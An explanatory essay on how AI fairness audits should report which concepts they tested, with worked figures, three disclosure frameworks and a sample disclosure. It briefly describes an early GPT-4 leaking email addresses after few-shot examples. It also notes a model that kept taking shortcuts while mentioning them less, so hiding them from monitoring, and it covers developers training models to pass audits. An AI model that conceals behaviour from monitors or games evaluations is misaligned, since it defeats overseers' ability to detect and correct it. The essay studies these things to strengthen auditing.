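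Public vocabulary grows. Hewitt and colleagues mention "doomscroll", a recent word that many people now understand. DisaBench's list includes "digital strain", a category that disabled contributors accepted as meaningful. People can recognise digital strain in their own experience and argue about whether a reply causes it, but they can't do that with a pattern that exists only in a network's activations unless somebody shows them what it does.

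An auditor can often do this without a good definition of the pattern. Suppose M17 appears in 60% of applications from disabled people and 10% of all others, and the model selects 20% of applications with M17 and 50% of those without it. If nothing else differs between the groups, the selection rates are

$$0.6 \times 20\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 32\%$$

for disabled applicants and

$$0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 50\% = 47\%$$

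for everyone else. The ratio is 0.68, which anyone familiar with hiring audits can understand and challenge. The company can no longer answer that the model never uses disability, since the effect on disabled applicants is the same whatever the pattern is called.

This translation into public terms works only if somebody thought to compare disabled applicants with others and had the records to do it. If M17 matches no group that anyone has recorded, the auditor can still show that it changes decisions and publish examples of applications that contain it. Applicants still wouldn't get a reason they could understand, which is a strong argument against using such a model for decisions that someone must be able to justify.

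## Reporting which concepts were checked

When a company announces that an audit found no bias in its hiring tool, the auditor may have tested for forty concepts or two. Readers can't tell which unless the report lists the concepts and explains where they came from.

### What readers need to know

A reader can judge a clean result if the report answers six questions:

1. Who chose the list, and for what purpose? *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting evaluations, recommends also reporting how the auditors got the job and who paid them.
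2. What does each concept mean, and where did the definition come from?
3. What did the auditor consider and leave out, and why?
4. How did the auditor find out which group each person belongs to, or which replies count as examples of a behaviour?
5. How much of the model's output do the listed concepts leave unexplained?
6. Did anyone search for problems beyond the list?

Official guidance already covers some of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. The guidance tells them to define what they are measuring in advance and to acknowledge anything they exclude. It also warns that automated grading favours concepts a machine can score easily. An auditor who drops "pity" because a program can't grade it should therefore report the omission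 and the reason.

Why an audit left out a concept matters as much as the fact that it did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists three reasons a report might give: the auditors lacked resources, the concept was irrelevant to the system, or the company denied access. Leaving out an irrelevant concept loses nothing, but if a company refuses access to its records on age, for example, readers have reason to be suspicious.

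Readers also need to know which decisions the auditor made before seeing the results. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can properly audit a claim about an AI agent unless its scope, its records and the rule for reaching a verdict are fixed before the check. Some problems only become apparent during the audit, so an auditor may have good reason to add a concept halfway through, but the report should mark it as a late addition.

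Finally, the report should say whether the company could have stopped its publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible contract clause that lets a developer block publication of the findings while disclosing the purpose and dates of the assessment. If half of all audits found a problem and every developer used this clause to hide it, none of the published findings would show a problem.

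### Three existing models

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out criteria for New York's hiring audits. In this approach, the company usually does the testing, and the auditor checks its evidence. The company must name the demographic categories that are out of scope, so a company that tested only sex and race would have to list the others. It must also explain how it collected people's demographic data and justify any guesses made by software.

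The rule has two weaknesses. It requires the company to name the categories it left out but not to explain why, and it applies to what the company gives the auditor, not to the published report. The published report must show whether the company met each criterion, but it only "can include" a description of what was out of scope. A reader might therefore learn that the company disclosed its omissions without learning what they were. The framework's researchers acknowledge that they all work for a firm that sells these audits.

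The second model concerns audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran such audits on US census survey data. When Tomar hid some people's race and sex from the methods under comparison, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. It changed more often, in 53.8% of cases, when Tomar reran the audit with complete data and a different random seed, so the first result doesn't show that missing data makes audits unreliable. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the 53.8% reflects more than the randomness of the methods. Tomar's Audit Disclosure Standard has nine fields meant to prevent misreadings such as blaming missing data for all the changes in the first result.

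| Question | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | The candidate methods; the rule for choosing among them; which of them make identical predictions |
| What is that comparison worth? | How often a rerun with complete labels changes the result; how many labels are missing; whether some groups lack more than others |
| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men; accuracy for the worst-served group; which group that is, and how often it changes |

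The last three fields can show when a narrower gap between groups is not an improvement. One method in Tomar's tests often narrowed the gap between races or sexes, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points for both the whole population and the worst-served group. A report that gave only the gap would have made the method look successful.

An auditor could fill in all nine fields without mentioning age or disability, because the standard doesn't require auditors to explain why they cover some traits and not others. The complete-data rerun is also harder in practice than in Tomar's experiment, where the hidden labels were available. An auditor who lacks some labels can rerun the audit only on the people whose labels are known. Tomar has not yet tested the standard with regulators or other intended readers.

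The third model comes from Eticas, a company that sells AI audits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) divides 70 risks into ten categories and separates each risk from its mechanisms, the ways it can occur. Leakage of sensitive information has four mechanisms. An AI model may reveal personal data that someone entered earlier, reproduce data it memorised in training, mix up different customers' data, or disclose the hidden instructions its operator gave it. Eticas has tests for the first two. Its records show the other two as "visible empty slots", so readers should be able to see that a clean result covers only two of the four mechanisms.

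Test conditions also affect the result. Galdon Clavell and colleagues illustrate their grading with published results for an early version of GPT-4. When simply asked, the model revealed none of the email addresses it had received. It revealed 51% after seeing one example of a model revealing an address, and 84% after seeing three. An auditor who ran only the first test could truthfully report "no leakage found". Eticas grades by the worst result, so the model receives an E, the lowest grade. The average of the three results, 45%, would not show how few examples it took to make the model reveal most of the addresses.

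Eticas publishes only 32 of the 70 risks and sets out the mechanisms for only a few worked examples. Someone reading an audit of a different risk can't see the empty slots unless the report includes them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat the withheld material as part of the firm's professional method and declare a commercial interest. They also compared their taxonomy with twelve risk areas for generative AI from the US standards agency NIST, a check that other auditors could copy with little effort. They found that the taxonomy covered seven areas directly and four partly, and they named the remaining one, intellectual property, as a gap.

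| What readers need | *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* | Tomar | Galdon Clavell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the list, and why | Mainly the law | Not covered | The firm, from its own audits |
| Definitions | Required | Required for the selection rule | Public for 32 of 70 risks |
| Omissions | Named to the auditor, without reasons | The rule for dropping small groups | Untested mechanisms, public only in examples |
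| Labels | How the company collected or inferred them | How many are missing, and whose | Left to each audit |
| Share left unexplained | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Search beyond the list | A risk assessment by the company | Not covered | Not covered |

### A sample disclosure

Suppose a company advertises its résumé-screening tool with the words "Independent audit finds no bias". The disclosure behind that sentence might look like this.

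| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Result | No impact ratio below 0.80. The lowest is 0.86, for Black women (180 of 600 selected) against white men (700 of 2,000). The 95% confidence interval is 0.75 to 0.98. |
| Who chose the list | The company's lawyers, to comply with New York City's law. The company paid the auditor and could not block this report. |
| Definitions | Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, from the federal EEO-1 form. "Selected" means that the tool sent the application to a recruiter. |
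| Left out | Age (the company refused access to birth dates), disability (no records), religion (no budget), non-binary applicants (no category on the form). |
| Labels | Applicants' own answers. Of 10,000 applicants, 2,400 gave none. The tool selected 20% of these and 33% of the others. |
| Left unexplained | Skills, experience and qualifications account for 55% of the uncertainty about the tool's decisions. |
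| Search beyond the list | A search of the model's activations suggested 12 patterns to test. One had a clear effect: adding a two-year career gap to 500 résumés cut the selection rate from 32% to 21%. |

The advertisement is now much less reassuring, because the audit supports only the claim that no ratio by sex, race and ethnicity fell below 0.80 among applicants who answered the questions. Even that is uncertain for Black women, because the interval for their ratio extends below 0.80.

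The applicants who didn't answer could also change the result. If none of them were white men and 600 were Black women, selected at the same 20% rate, the tool would have selected 300 of 1,200 Black women, or 25%, and the ratio would be 0.71. This case is extreme but is possible given the records.

The career gap is probably the most useful entry for an employer thinking of buying the tool. Many people have gaps because they were ill or caring for children, so the penalty could fall heavily on disabled people and mothers. The disclosure doesn't show that this happens, but the employer can use it to decide what to ask about next, which they couldn't do with a report of "no bias found".

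### Would a public list help developers cheat?

A developer that knows what an audit covers can train its model to pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it was supposed to measure.

US bank regulators have had a similar argument. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession, and the results affect how much capital they must hold. Business groups sued over the secrecy of the framework, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed disclosing its models, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Governor Michael Barr objected because he expected banks to move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and thought that public comment could make the models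 slow to change, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) nevertheless finalised reforms in September 2026 to make the test more transparent. According to Campbell's (2026) *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, the vote was 6–1, and the public can now comment on the scenarios and models every year. It is too early to know whether Barr was right.

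Barr's warning was about the details of the models, since banks already knew that the test covered recessions. Auditors can likewise publish the concepts and their definitions but keep the test questions private. If a developer learns that an audit covers disability and stops its model from penalising disabled applicants, the audit has worked. Publication does harm when it lets the developer train on the exact résumés in the test and leave the model's treatment of other applicants unchanged.

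The Canadian government takes a similar position in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It favors openness by default, except for dangerous information, techniques for attacking models, and test questions that could end up in training data. These exceptions rarely cover the name of a concept such as "disability". ISED adds that evaluators may have to hold back a large share of their questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies also promise not to keep or train on an auditor's questions.

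Keeping audit questions private helps less when a model can learn to hide the behaviour. Google's accidental penalty led its model to mention shortcuts less often, but not to take fewer of them. For concepts such as deception, auditors may therefore also need to keep their detection methods private, at least from the people who train the model.

Independent reviewers should still see the details that can't be made public. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a confidential panel examine research materials that are too dangerous to publish. Papers reviewed this way would still have to state the scope of their claims. The same rule would suit audits, though *Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious, recommending a public summary of an audit's scope but saying that the details would often be inappropriate to disclose. If a summary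 listed "fairness" without naming the groups checked, readers couldn't judge a finding of no problems.

### Keeping some of the list unpredictable

An auditor can also test for a few concepts without announcing them. A developer that prepared only for the public list may fail these tests, while one that dealt with discrimination more broadly should do better. However, the developer can't object to a poor definition before the test, and readers can't be sure that the auditor didn't pick the extra concepts after seeing the results. To show when the concepts were chosen, the auditor can give a regulator a sealed list before testing and publish it afterwards. If the auditor never publishes the list, readers have to take the result on trust.

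Rotating lists are more open. Suppose an auditor publishes a pool of $N$ concepts and tests a random $k$ of them each year. If the test for a concept always detects a fault, the chance of finding that fault within $t$ years is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^t$$

If an auditor tests five concepts each year, drawn at random from a pool of 20, a given concept has a 25% chance of being tested in the first year and a 58% chance within three. The developer has a reason to prepare for all 20, but 15 go untested each year, and the people they concern may wait a long time for results. Results from different years are also hard to compare. An auditor should therefore test the concepts for legally protected groups every year and rotate only the others.

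A third possibility is to hire a second auditor who draws up a list without seeing the first. This differs from having someone repeat the original audit, which *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests as a way to inspect auditors' work. A repeat can catch mistakes, but it keeps the gaps in the list. Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method that ecologists use to count animals. If the first auditor finds $n_1$ problems, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

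$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one auditor finds eight problems and another finds six, with four in common, the estimated total is 12. Together they have found ten, so about two remain. This assumes that the auditors work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. Auditors with similar training tend to notice the same problems and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The second auditor should therefore have a different background.

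Two audits cost more than one, and if their results differ, the company can advertise only the more favorable result. The contract for both audits should require the company to publish the two lists of concepts and the two results together.
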